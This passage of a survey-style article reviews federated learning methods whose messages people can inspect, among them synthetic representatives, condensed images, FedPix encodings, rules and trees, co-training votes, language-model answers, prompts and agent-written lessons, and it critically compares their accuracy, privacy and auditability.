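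A single synthetic point may be unable to match the gradient of a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary with a margin on either side. A record on the correct side and beyond the margin adds nothing to the gradient, while every other record adds its full share. If three of ten records in a class are in the second group, the bias gradient is 30% of its maximum, but a single point can produce only 0% or 100%. *Representative Learning for Distributed Support Vector Machines* therefore uses "clouded" representatives, which have a location and a spread. Part of a cloud can lie inside the margin, so a cloud can produce the 30% gradient. The parties exchange these clouds, and each party trains on its own records plus everyone else's clouds.

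In 100 simulated datasets with overlapping classes and uneven class proportions across three parties, score matching with clouds was 75–80% accurate, about the same as training on the pooled data. FedAvg was 73–77% accurate, and score matching with plain points was only 67–69% accurate.

Plain class averages with a spread attached did as well as score matching, at 76–80%. The weights learned from them were much further from the pooled solution (about 0.66–0.69, compared with 0.05–0.07 for score matching), but this hardly affected the predictions. An average is easier to explain than a point found by optimisation. It also doesn't depend on the current model, so each party has to send it only once. When the parties exchanged score-matched clouds only once, their models never agreed. Fan and colleagues did not test plain averages on images, so it is unclear how much their search adds.

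The same paper provides some evidence for the suspicion about FedAvg. On Ionosphere, a standard two-class dataset, score matching reached 92.8% and FedAvg reached 88.6% when the parties took 40 local steps between exchanges. Both methods reached 92.8% when the parties communicated after every step.

The paper's argument rests on communication load and uneven data, not on readability. For curved boundaries, the message no longer looks like a record. Each party sends coefficients that describe its representative in terms of a shared set of reference records, plus a matrix for the spread. In the experiments, this reference set was 10% of the training records, which all parties could see. The paper proposes building it from representatives in future.

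### What a person would see

In one example, Fan and colleagues used each network to build a representative from eight handwritten zeros. The MLP's looked close to a natural zero, while the CNN's had extra disturbances, especially in the background. They infer that more complex models need larger changes to the average image, which makes the representative harder for people to interpret.

This finding is based on only one digit, but it counts against their case. Representatives came closest to conventional training and did best against FedAvg with the CNN, which also produced the less natural image. A tighter bound $s$ would make the image look more like the average but match the gradient less closely. Fan and colleagues did not measure how much this would reduce accuracy.

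Fan and colleagues also did not ask anyone to use the images, for example to find a mislabelled batch or a broken camera. They base their claim that people can understand representatives on the format and on their own view of the examples. They leave how to bring human oversight into training to future work.

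## Sending condensed or compressed images

Fan and colleagues replace one batch of records with one synthetic point. In a larger body of work, each client replaces its whole dataset with a small synthetic one meant to train a model about as well as the full data would. Researchers call this dataset condensation or distillation. With photographs, the synthetic samples are images, often ten or fewer per class. The server pools the images from all clients and trains a model on them.

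### How a client condenses its data

The client starts with some initial images and adjusts their pixels until they affect a model in the same way as the real images. There are two common ways to define this. In gradient matching, the synthetic images of a class should produce nearly the same gradient as the real ones, which is also the aim of a representative. In distribution matching, they should produce the same average activity inside a network. For each class, the client minimises:

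$$\left\|\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}h_w(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\tilde x\in S}h_w(\tilde x)\right\|^2$$

Here $D$ is the set of real images, $S$ is the synthetic set, and $h_w(x)$ is the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes for image $x$.

This formula constrains only averages, so many synthetic sets fit equally well and the result depends on where the client starts. Suppose Ada's clinic has four returning patients, with Ada at (2, 1), Cora at (4, 1) and two others at (3, 2) and (5, 2). Their average is (3.5, 1.5). For simplicity, let $h$ be the record itself. If the clinic starts with copies of Ada's and Cora's records, their average is (3, 1). Gradient descent then shifts both copies by (0.5, 0.5), to (2.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 1.5), so each stays close to a real patient's record. If the clinic starts from (0, 0) and (0, 1) instead, it ends at (3.5, 1) and (3.5, 2), which also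 match the average but didn't start as any patient's records.

Real systems match a network's activity at many slightly different parameter settings, which constrains the samples more. Systems still differ in how they initialize the samples. *FedDM* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from randomly chosen real images. *FedVCK* (2024), a method for medical images, starts from random noise to keep patients' pixels out of the result.

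### A way to save bandwidth

Most of this work aimed to reduce communication, and *Exemplar-condensed Federated Class-incremental Learning* (2024) gives the same reason for using condensation in federated learning. *FedSynth* (Hu, Goetz and colleagues, 2022) treats synthetic data purely as compression. Each client looks for a synthetic dataset that can train a model to do well on the client's real data. The server trains on this dataset only to recover the client's updated model, then averages the models as usual.

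On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, messages 5.8 times smaller than a full update gave 68.6% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for FedAvg and 68.2% when clients sent a random part of their update. When the messages were 11.6 times smaller, sending a random part did better, at 67.3% compared with 63.3%.

This objective does not require the synthetic images to be readable. Hu and colleagues also tried letting the labels vary freely, so an image's label could be any list of numbers instead of a class name. Accuracy depended on how the server used the images. Ten synthetic images in a single batch gave 11.9% accuracy, while ten used one after another gave 56.5%. A person could not tell what one of these images contributes to training without knowing its place in the sequence.

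FedDM's samples are more likely to be readable, because each one has a real class label and starts as a real photograph. In every round, each client spends 1,000 iterations adjusting up to ten images per class, and the server then trains on the images from all clients. Xiong and colleagues tested this with ten clients on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. After 20 rounds the model reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for the best of four methods that average models. For their small network, FedDM sent 2.8 million numbers per round instead of 3.2 million, and the saving would be larger for a bigger network.

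Xiong and colleagues also tried having the clients send the same number of real images, which gave 68.7% accuracy, about one percentage point less than the synthetic images. Most of FedDM's accuracy therefore seems to come from giving the server images from every client, with the 1,000 iterations adding little. Whether the iterations add any privacy depends on how far they move the images from the originals. They also describe a version with differential privacy, in which the client adds noise to each step of the search. That noise protects only what the steps take from the data, so the guarantee could not extend to a starting image copied from a real record.

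*DistDD* (Wang and Wang, 2024) moves the synthesis to the server. The clients send a gradient for each class, and the server builds synthetic images whose gradients match the total. An engineer can then try different network designs on the synthetic images without involving the clients again. On CIFAR-10, with 100 images per class, networks trained on the synthetic set reached between 57.3% and 78.2% accuracy, depending on how unevenly the clients' data were distributed. FedAvg reached between 65.9% and 86.3%.

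DistDD gives the operator pictures of the pooled data, but the participants still send gradients they can't read. The basic method needs only the sum of those gradients, so it could in principle work with secure aggregation. However, Wang and Wang's defence against mislabelled data takes the median of each gradient entry across clients, so the server has to see every client's gradient.

Two other systems need only one round of communication. Holland and colleagues developed CollabDM, and *One-shot Federated Learning via Synthetic Distiller-Distillate Communication* (2024) introduced FedSD2C, in which clients send an encoded form of their synthetic images.

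### How FedPix works

*FedPix* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that uploads have the same form as the original data, which lets users audit what leaves their device. It also aims to keep clients' computation very low and to make uploads useful for classification but hard to turn back into the originals.

FedPix doesn't condense many images into a few. Each client sends a reduced version of every training image, together with its label. A small neural network called the encoder does the reduction. By default it turns a 32×32 colour image into an 8×8 one, which takes 192 numbers instead of 3,072. One round works as follows:

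1. The server sends the current encoder to the clients.
2. Each client runs the encoder once on each image and uploads the small images with their labels. It does no training.
3. The server enlarges the small images to the original size and trains a classifier on them.
4. The server freezes the classifier and notes which enlarged images it classifies correctly.
5. The server runs the enlarged images through the encoder a second time, enlarges the results and uses them to improve the encoder.

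The second encoding is needed because the server has no originals to train the encoder on. It uses each enlarged upload as a stand-in for a photograph and adjusts the encoder to minimise a combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{ce} + \mathcal{L}_{ssim} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{psnr}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the classifier's error on the twice-encoded images, counted only for those it classified correctly in step 4. The other two terms measure how similar an image is before and after the second encoding. SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. PSNR compares them pixel by pixel, in decibels, and is also higher for more similar images. The server minimises all three terms, which trains the encoder to make its output look as little like the input as possible while keeping the class recognisable to the classifier.

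The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance. On CIFAR-10, a $\lambda$ of 0.01 gave 61.3% accuracy and an SSIM of 0.14 between uploads and originals. Accuracy peaked at 65.5% when $\lambda$ was 0.035, and larger values raised the SSIM to about 0.45 without improving accuracy.

The stand-ins are a weak point in the design because an encoder that makes blurry, already encoded images unrecognizable may not do the same to real photographs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show that the two goals are equivalent.

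### Accuracy and client time

Zhao and colleagues tested FedPix on CIFAR-10, MNIST (digits), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). Ten clients with different mixes of classes took part in every round. Training stopped when accuracy improved by less than 1% between rounds. The table gives average results on CIFAR-10 over ten runs. One of the methods they compared was split federated learning, in which the client runs the first layers of the network and sends their output.

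| Method | Accuracy | SSIM between upload and original | SSIM after reconstruction attack | Client time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 65.98% | – | – | 1,223 s |
| CollabDM | 31.86% | 0.76 | – | 2,570 s |
| FedDM | 45.10% | 0.96 | – | 2,479 s |
| FedSD2C | 44.15% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 493 s |
| Split federated learning | 42.12% | – | 1.00 | 412 s |
| FedPix | 65.63% | 0.24 | 0.33 | 49 s |

FedPix came within half a percentage point of FedAvg's accuracy while using 4% of its client time. It had the highest accuracy on the other three datasets, with 99.18% on MNIST, 89.97% on FashionMNIST and 82.24% on BloodMNIST. The time saving is believable, since the client only runs a forward pass through a small network. In a separate test, a phone with a 2018 processor took about 0.85 seconds to encode each photograph.

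The accuracy comparison is less convincing. FedDM reached 45.1% in Zhao and colleagues' test but 69.7% in Xiong and colleagues' own test, which also used CIFAR-10, ten clients and the same degree of unevenness. When nearly all of each client's data came from one class, FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, reached 11.4% in Zhao and colleagues' test and 40.3% in Xiong and colleagues'. The stopping rule may well explain much of these gaps, because it ends training after a single slow round, and model averaging tends to improve slowly on uneven data. The two groups also used different implementations and settings.

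The claim that FedPix handles uneven data well is easier to accept, because its accuracy stayed between 63% and 65% however Zhao and colleagues divided the classes. The server trains one classifier on all the uploads, so it hardly matters which client an image came from. The number of clients made little difference to FedPix either. Its accuracy went from 65.8% with one client to 65.1% with 100, while FedAvg's fell from 78.5% to 39.0%. With one client there are no separate models to average, so the gap between the two methods suggests that the encoding itself lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points.

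The size of the uploads behind the main result is also unclear. When Zhao and colleagues varied the image size on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 37.1% with 4×4 images to 65.1% with 24×24 images. The main result of 65.6% is close to the 24×24 result, although the default size is 8×8. A 24×24 image contains 1,728 numbers, more than half as many as an original CIFAR-10 image.

### What the server could recover

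FedDM's synthetic images are close to copies of real ones. Their SSIM with the originals was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on BloodMNIST, but lower on FashionMNIST (0.81) and MNIST (0.73). We would expect this from the clinic example, because the search starts at real records. FedPix's images look much less like the originals, but each client sends far more of them. In Xiong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setting, a FedDM client sends about 90 images per round, while a FedPix client sends an altered version of every image it trains on.

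Zhao and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. The server has the encoder because it trained it. In their first attack, the server searches for an image whose encoding matches the upload. This raised the SSIM with the original from 0.24 to 0.33 on CIFAR-10. FedSD2C resisted the same kind of attack better, with an SSIM of 0.12, but its accuracy was over 20 percentage points lower.

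A stronger attacker has other images of the same kind and uses them to train a network that undoes the encoding. On CIFAR-10, the network's reconstructions reached an SSIM of 0.44, nearly twice that of the uploads. On the other datasets, they reached between 0.38 and 0.56. Zhao and colleagues conclude that someone can recover more from an upload than its appearance suggests, and they don't regard these attacks as the worst case.

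They also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the attacker was right 49–58% of the time, depending on the upload size, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that a result near chance doesn't rule out leakage.

FedPix offers no formal privacy guarantee, as Zhao and colleagues state. Clients send the labels unprotected, so the server would learn that one of the patients at Ada's clinic came back within a month. FedPix also doesn't limit what leaks over several rounds. The encoder changes each round, so a server could collect different versions of the same image and combine them. Secure aggregation wouldn't help, because the server needs the individual images to train the classifier.

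### Images that may not be legible

To see which parts of FedPix matter, Zhao and colleagues removed some of them. In one version, they replaced the encoder with ordinary downsampling, so clients sent thumbnails. In another, they kept the encoder but dropped the two terms that penalise similarity. Each pair of figures in the table gives accuracy and then the SSIM between uploads and originals.

| Dataset | Thumbnails | Encoder without similarity terms | Full FedPix |
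|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.66%, 0.83 | 65.68%, 0.32 | 66.66%, 0.38 |
| BloodMNIST | 86.58%, 0.90 | 76.48%, 0.24 | 81.75%, 0.34 |
| FashionMNIST | 89.72%, 0.97 | 89.72%, 0.14 | 89.70%, 0.11 |
| MNIST | 99.15%, 0.85 | 99.19%, 0.21 | 98.97%, 0.23 |

Thumbnails gave at least as high accuracy as full FedPix on all four datasets, though the differences on FashionMNIST and MNIST are tiny. They also looked far more like the original images. Most of the drop in similarity comes from the learned encoder, even without the terms designed to reduce similarity. This is unsurprising, because the encoder isn't trained to make its output look like its input, so it can produce any pattern the classifier can use.

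On three of the four datasets, SSIM was higher with the extra terms. This increase may be due to chance, because the runs varied a lot, especially on CIFAR-10, where the 0.32 has a standard deviation of 0.22. Still, there is little sign that the terms reliably improve privacy, and Zhao and colleagues say that adding a privacy term sometimes made it worse.

Making uploads look unlike the originals also conflicts with the first requirement. Zhao and colleagues want users to inspect an upload and compare it with the original, but they train the encoder to make that comparison difficult. A low SSIM doesn't prove that an image is unreadable, since a photographic negative of a handwritten seven would score very low and still be easy to read. But an encoder trained to produce images that a classifier can label could just as easily output coloured blotches, particularly at 8×8 pixels.

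Nobody has checked which of these a user would see. Zhao and colleagues list auditability among the things they evaluate, but their experiments measure accuracy, similarity, attacks, computing time and communication. They argue that the upload is auditable because it is an image. They report in their ethics statement that the work involved no human subjects, and they leave tools for inspecting uploads to future work. They concede that looking at an upload cannot establish that its private details are unrecoverable.

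This matters most to a participant who has to decide by eye whether an upload is safe to send. The server may be able to restore a good part of the original from an image that looks like harmless noise. With a thumbnail, the participant would at least see roughly what the server sees. Software can sharpen thumbnails too, though. Zhao and colleagues don't report any reconstruction attack on them, so it is unclear how much protection the encoder adds.

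The operator has a different problem, which shows up in the theory behind FedPix. Zhao and colleagues model an image as a part that determines its class plus a "nuisance" part that has nothing to do with the class. If the original has $d$ numbers and the upload has $r$, and $r$ is large enough to hold the first part, a suitable encoder can preserve everything relevant to the class. The best possible reconstruction then misses a share of the original's variation equal to:

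$$1-\frac{r}{d}$$

That is 94% for an 8×8 upload and 44% for a 24×24 one. These figures assume all directions in the data vary equally and independently. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are alike, so even a small thumbnail preserves much of the picture. Zhao and colleagues present the model as an idealisation, not a guarantee for the actual encoder.

Even an encoder that worked exactly as the theory describes would have limited use for debugging. A scratch on a lens or snow on a parked car counts as nuisance if it has nothing to do with the class. The better the encoder removes such details, the less an operator can learn from the uploads about a faulty camera or an unusual client. When the classifier's prediction differs from an image's label, as it often will for mislabelled images, the server leaves the image out of the term that preserves class information. The encoder is therefore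 not directly trained to keep the details that would reveal the labelling mistake.

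## Sending rules, predictions or text

An image or a synthetic patient record shows what a client's data look like, but the reader still has to work out the pattern. A client could send the pattern itself, for example the rule that patients with three or more earlier visits usually come back. A nurse can disagree with that rule, and another clinic can test it on its own records. But somebody has to decide beforehand what form the statements will take, and the client can't share anything that doesn't fit.

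Faults are also much easier to spot in some kinds of statement than in others. Suppose again that one clinic's software has multiplied every visit count by ten.

### Counts and coefficients

Counts make this fault obvious. If most clinics report an average of 2.5 earlier visits and one reports 25, the operator can ask that clinic about it without knowing anything about the model. Counts also add up exactly, which suits secure aggregation, but the operator would then see only the total and couldn't tell which clinic had the problem.

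Separate counts for each feature can't show how the features relate to each other, though. Suppose two clinics each have 100 patients, of whom 50 visited often and 50 came back. The clinics would send the same counts even if all the frequent visitors came back at one and none did at the other. A table counting every combination of features would distinguish the two clinics, but for 20 yes-or-no features it would need more than a million cells. For photographs, counts of pixel values leave out most of what a model has to learn.

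Coefficients do describe relationships. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as interpretable if its intended user can understand its decisions intuitively and without extra computation. Linear and logistic regression meet this definition. In the clinics' logistic model, a visits weight of 0.7 means that each extra visit about doubles the odds of the patient coming back. The clinic with the tenfold counts would have a weight near 0.07. The operator would see that this clinic differs but couldn't tell why, because earlier visits might really matter less there.

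This reading works only if the clinic has finished training, because half-trained weights still depend on their starting values. Averaging can also hide differences between clinics. If visits raise the odds at one clinic and lower them at another, weights of 0.7 and −0.7 average to zero, which is true of neither clinic. In their review of 37 studies, Lopez-Ramos and colleagues similarly found that combining interpretability measures across clients gave general insights but diluted local patterns. Only one of the 37 studies measured how federated training affects a model's explanations.

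A linear model also misses combined effects, such as medicines mattering only for frequent visitors, unless somebody adds an input for the combination.

### Rules and trees

Rules can express such combinations directly. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record, and each path through the tree is a rule. The faulty clinic's tree would test whether a patient had 30 or more earlier visits, while the other clinics' trees would test for three or more, so a reader would probably guess the cause at once.

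Trees and rules are harder to merge than coefficients. If one clinic's tree splits first on visits and another's splits first on medicines, the trees have no matching entries to average. Rules can also be combined in more than one way. Suppose one clinic predicts a return for patients with three or more visits, and another for patients with five or more medicines. Joining the rules with OR flags patients who meet either condition, while AND flags only those who meet both.

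Zhang and Yu (2023), in *LR-XFL*, describe a method that makes this choice automatically. A round works as follows:

1. Each client trains a network on its own data. For photographs, the first part of the network converts the picture into named concepts such as "notched tail", and the last part picks out the few concepts that matter for each class.
2. The client writes one rule per example by joining these concepts with AND. It then merges the example rules into one rule per class.
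3. The client sends its class rules to the server, together with its model update and its vote for AND or OR.
4. The server adopts the connector with the most votes and searches for the combination of rules that is most accurate on its own labelled records.
5. The server averages the model updates, giving more weight to clients whose rules it used, and sends out the new model.

To choose a connector, a client checks whether concepts tend to exclude each other. One of its two measures is:

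$$D=\frac{\sum_i p_{ii}}{\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the number of example rules that contain both concept $i$ and concept $j$. A picture of an odd digit shows only one of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so each rule contains one concept and $D$ is 1. If every bird rule has five concepts, each rule adds 5 to the numerator and 25 to the denominator, so $D$ is 0.2. The client votes for OR if $D$ or the other measure exceeds a threshold, which Zhang and Yu set at 0.9 for $D$.

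The weight of client $k$ in step 5 is:

$$w_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i}$$

In this formula, $p_k$ is the number of client $k$'s rules in the chosen combination. A client with no chosen rules gets no weight, which protects the model from clients with bad labels. It could also exclude a client whose data are correct but unusual, if the server's records contain no similar cases.

Zhang and Yu tested LR-XFL with ten clients, each holding a random tenth of the client data. The tasks were to tell odd digits from even ones (MNIST), identify 200 bird species (CUB), recognise electoral democracies (V-Dem) and predict whether intensive-care patients would recover (MIMIC-II). In the last column of the table, each client sent only a decision tree, and the server kept the best one.

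| Dataset | Accuracy of the LR-XFL model | Accuracy of its rules | Agreement between rules and model | Accuracy of the best client's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.96% | 99.95% | 99.97% | 99.78% |
| CUB | 89.49% | 90.67% | 99.64% | 83.22% |
| V-Dem | 93.08% | 93.08% | 100.00% | 92.55% |
| MIMIC-II | 82.02% | 65.15% | 79.21% | 76.40% |

The best example of merging comes from the bird dataset, where the rule for Swainson's warbler, combined from four clients, requires an all-purpose bill that isn't shorter than the head, a notched tail, a brown crown and a throat that isn't white. Zhang and Yu report 100% accuracy for this rule, higher than for any single client's rule. When they forced the server to combine rules with OR on this dataset, overall rule accuracy fell from 90.67% to 76.29%.

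However, the bird figures are hard to interpret. A rule that never matched any bird would be right about 99.5% of the time by the formula Zhang and Yu give, because each species accounts for only about one picture in 200. So either the rules are poor or the experiments used a stricter measure than the formula.

The medical results are the most worrying for anyone relying on the rules. The rules' predictions differ from the network's for about one patient in five and are correct much less often. A doctor who read the rules would get a misleading account of how the model decides. The network's lead over FedAvg with the same architecture (82.02% against 80.89%) is also weak evidence, because it amounts to two patients in a test set of about 178.

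LR-XFL doesn't replace parameter updates either, because clients send both rules and updates. Only the clients that sent trees didn't send updates. They did nearly as well on two datasets and about six percentage points worse on the other two. That comparison favors the trees, because every client had a random sample of the data. If each client had data on only a few bird species, the server couldn't have found one tree that covered every species.

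A fixed threshold can treat a patient with three visits very differently from one with two. Fuzzy rules avoid this by using labels such as low, medium and high, which can apply to a degree. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2026) describes a common type, in which the prediction is an average of all the rules' outputs, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. For example, if four visits count as 0.75 high and one medicine counts as 0.8 low, a rule for patients with high visits and low medicines applies with a strength of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Clients would first have to agree on what the labels mean, because "high" might mean three visits at one clinic and eight at another.

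A system can have too many rules for people to follow, even when each rule is readable. *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks* (2019) gives the number of possible rules as $p^d$ for $d$ inputs with $p$ labels each, so ten inputs with three labels each give 59,049 possible rules. *Concise Fuzzy System Modeling Integrating Soft Subspace Clustering and Sparse Learning* (2019) says that decision trees also become too hard for people to follow as they grow complex.

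Rules also need named features. The bird dataset has 312 attributes per picture, of which Zhang and Yu used 108. Most photo collections have no such attributes, and a rule about single pixels would not help people interpret an update. Rules would suit next-word prediction on phones even less.

### Votes on shared examples

Clients can avoid merging rules by sharing only their models' predictions. *Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2023) proposes federated co-training, or FedCT, in which all clients hold the same public set of unlabelled examples. Each client trains on its own data, labels the public examples and sends those labels to the server. The server takes a majority vote on each example and returns the winning labels. The clients add the newly labelled examples to their own training data and continue training.

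These are hard labels, meaning that a client sends only its chosen class, not a probability for each class. Abourayya and colleagues chose them mainly for privacy, but they also let clients use any kind of classifier, so one clinic could train a decision tree while another trained a neural network. The messages are also small. On FashionMNIST, labels for 10,000 public images took about 12 KB per round, compared with 2.6 MB for FedAvg.

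With five clients and evenly distributed data, FedCT matched FedAvg's 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It was more accurate on chest X-rays (78% against 74%) and less accurate on brain scans (64% against 66%). The next table shows its results with decision trees and with RuleFit, which builds a weighted set of rules. "Pooled" means training one model on all the clients' data.

| Dataset | Tree, FedCT | Tree, pooled | RuleFit, FedCT | RuleFit, pooled |
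|---|---|---|---|---|
| WineQuality | 95% | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| BreastCancer | 89% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| AdultsIncome | 81% | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| Mushroom | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Covertype | 88% | 94% | 73% | 76% |

Readable models still work when trained this way, losing at most six percentage points. It is less clear how much the votes helped, because the table has no column for clients that trained alone. On easy tasks with evenly distributed data, a client might do nearly as well by itself. Abourayya and colleagues also count random forests and XGBoost as interpretable, but both combine many trees, and few people could follow an entire model of either kind.

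FedCT produces no global model, so five clinics could finish with five different trees. The trees may be similarly accurate, but an auditor would have to read all five.

A vote is easy to read but doesn't show why a clinic made its prediction. The clinic with the tenfold visit counts would learn that patients return after about 30 visits, and would predict that hardly any of the public patients will come back. The operator would notice that the clinic's votes were unusual, but to find the cause, they would have to rule out a real difference in its patients.

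Voting works badly when each client's data covers only a few classes, since a client trained only on sevens and nines will label every digit as one or the other. In an extreme test with ten clients, FedCT's accuracy fell to 62.5%, compared with 73.5% for FedAvg. Requiring a qualified majority, with a quorum of 90%, raised FedCT's accuracy to 73.6%. Votes can also share only what the clients' labels for the public examples reveal. With CIFAR-10 as the private data, accuracy was 77% when the public images came from the same source and 65% when they came from CIFAR-100, which has no classes in common with CIFAR-10.

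### Answers to shared prompts

Majority voting breaks down for open-ended text, because two language models will rarely give the same answer word for word. Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, replace the vote with what they call semantic consensus. Their method, FedCoFiT, has five steps:

1. Each client fine-tunes a language model on its private data.
2. It answers a shared set of public prompts, 500 in the main experiments, and sends the answers to the server.
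3. The server runs every answer through a sentence encoder, a small network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers.
4. For each prompt, the server groups similar answers, takes the largest group and picks the answer nearest its centre.
5. The server returns the chosen answers as pseudo-labels, and each client trains on them along with its own data.

The chosen answer is always one that a client's model wrote, so a reader can trace it to its source. The amount of data sent depends on the number and length of the answers, not the size of the model. Clients can also use different models.

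Abourayya and colleagues compared FedCoFiT with three methods that share adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the main model stays fixed. The table gives some results for LLaMA-7B with ten clients. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, MMLU tests knowledge, and MT-Bench scores conversations.

| Measure | Pooled data | FedIT | FLoRA | FlexLoRA | FedCoFiT |
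|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, after training on Dolly | 54.18 | 50.37 | 53.29 | 52.61 | 54.36 |
| MMLU, after training on Wizard | 34.28 | 31.46 | 34.92 | 34.85 | 34.89 |
| MT-Bench, after training on ShareGPT | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 3.36 | 3.45 |
| Data sent for the Dolly run | – | 3.13 GB | 20.63 GB | 3.75 GB | 0.006 GB |

FedCoFiT clearly requires less communication than sending adapters. Abourayya and colleagues estimate a saving of up to a factor of 1,006 for a model with 405 billion parameters, but they count the traffic of ten clients for FedCoFiT and only one for the adapters. With equal numbers of clients, their formulas would give a factor of about 10,000.

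The evidence for equal quality is weaker. Many of the gaps are below one point, the tables don't report the spread between runs, and training lasted only one to three rounds. With TinyLlama, the smallest model, all methods scored between 21 and 23 on MMLU. Guessing among four options would give 25, so those scores can't show that one method teaches the model more than another.

The public prompts also came from the same dataset as the private training data. Using prompts from two other instruction datasets made little difference, but conversational prompts lowered TinyLlama's IFEval score from about 51 to 46.9. Using 100 or fewer prompts lowered it to about 48.

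An operator can read any answer, although ten clients answering 500 prompts each produce 5,000 answers per round. The answers show how a client's model behaves on those prompts, but not which private records caused that behaviour. The consensus step also favours common answers. If nine hospitals recommend the usual treatment and one recommends something different because its patients have a rare condition, the server will discard that hospital's answer. The other clients will never receive it, though a person reading the original answers could still find it.

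### Prompts revised from written criticism

In *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) improve the prompt, the model's written instructions for a task, instead of the model's parameters. In their method, FedTextGrad, a client's language model answers a question using the current prompt. It then compares its answer with the correct one, writes a criticism and revises the prompt. The criticism takes the place of a gradient. After a few revisions, each client sends its prompt to the server, which merges the prompts and returns the result.

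This kind of message is the most direct so far because people can read the same text that steers the model. An operator who found a bad instruction could delete it.

The server can merge prompts by placing them one after another (concatenation) or by having a language model summarise them. Chen and colleagues tried both methods on three sets of reasoning problems, using three clients and Llama-3.1-8B.

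| Task | Concatenation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 90% | 88% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 69% | 55% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 94% | 92% |

Concatenating the clients' prompts keeps every instruction, including contradictory ones, but the merged prompt soon becomes too long. Suppose three clients start with a prompt of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and their revisions don't change its length. The merged prompt has 300 tokens after one round and 8,100 after four. A fifth round would make it far exceed the 8,192-token limit that Chen and colleagues give for GPT-4.

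Summaries stay short but lose details that the model needs, most clearly in arithmetic. Chen and colleagues think this happens because summaries pack information unevenly, so they instruct the summarising model to spread it out. This worked better than a plain summary on counting and GSM8K, but they don't claim a gain for arithmetic. If they are right, a prompt's wording matters as well as its content, and a person could understand every instruction and still misjudge how the prompt will affect the model.

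Accuracy fell sharply as the number of clients grew, which is a serious problem for a federated method. Stronger models lost less accuracy under federation, at least with three clients. GPT-4 reached 98% on counting, compared with 99% when one party had all the data. All three tasks have answers that a program can check, and they mostly require skills the model already has. A prompt is a poor way to teach a model a weak statistical pattern across thousands of patients, or what a new kind of scan looks like.

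### Lessons written by agents

In 2026 several groups extended this idea to agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools. In *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), each agent solves its own tasks, reviews what worked and writes short instructions for when and how to use a technique. The agents send these instructions to a server, but not the original problems or their full working. The server groups related instructions, including ones from different fields, and distils them into a library of general lessons that all agents receive, without changing any model's parameters.

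Yao and colleagues built one library from 23 everyday office and research tasks in the PinchBench benchmark. They tested it on those tasks, on other PinchBench tasks and on ClawEval, a separate benchmark.

| Test | Agents alone | All notes pooled | Distilled library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used to build the library | 84.1% | 87.0% | 94.2% |
| Other PinchBench tasks | 84.7% | 76.9% | 92.2% |
| ClawEval score | 56.5 | 69.6 | 74.7 |

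The libraries for these tasks held about 25 lessons on average and were at most a few thousand tokens long, so a person could read one in a few minutes. On ClawEval, the library also outperformed a set of human-written skills, which scored 61.9. The distillation matters, because pooling the notes made agents worse on the other PinchBench tasks.

A person reading the library can't tell how well founded each lesson is. In a test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, agents working alone answered only 2.5% correctly, so most of their notes came from failed attempts. The library distilled from those notes still raised accuracy to 9.9%, which Yao and colleagues see as a form of self-correction. But the server had no correct answers to check the lessons against, and a plausible lesson built on mistakes would look the same as a sound one.

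Asking another language model to judge the lessons may not help much. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues drew lessons from one year's machine-learning papers and asked whether those lessons could have guided the next year's papers. Three language models answered yes for 93.5–99.5% of papers. A human evaluator, who saw only 50 highly rated papers and didn't know which method had produced which lessons, answered yes for 56%.

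Some lessons are true only in certain places. The rule that patients who take many medicines usually return may hold at a geriatric clinic but not at a sports clinic. *FedWorld* (2026), which covers agents that learn how their surroundings respond, notes that conventional federated methods don't determine where an explicit rule remains valid. Written lessons are still a small part of the field. *FedSkillGit* (2026), which applies version control to agents' skills, says that federated methods mostly exchange parameters or other model-related representations.

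### Readable messages and readable models

FedTextGrad's clients send plain English, but the language model that follows the prompt is still opaque. FedCoFiT uses readable answers to train a network with billions of parameters, which is also opaque. Someone who has read every message in either system may still be unable to explain any of the model's predictions.

In *Interpretable collaborative data analysis on distributed data*, Imakura, Inaba and colleagues (2020) give each party a decision tree, even though the parties send nothing that people can read. Each party condenses its records with a secret function. Ada's clinic might multiply her number of visits (2) by 0.6 and her number of medicines (1) by −0.8, then send the sum, 0.4. Another clinic would use different multipliers, so a central analyst couldn't compare the results directly.

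To get around this, all parties use their secret functions to condense the same public or made-up records, known as anchor data. The analyst compares the results to convert all the parties' data to a common form. The analyst trains a model on the combined data, uses it to label the anchor records and returns those labels. Each party fits a decision tree to the labelled anchor records, which still have ordinary columns such as visits and medicines. The whole process takes a single round.

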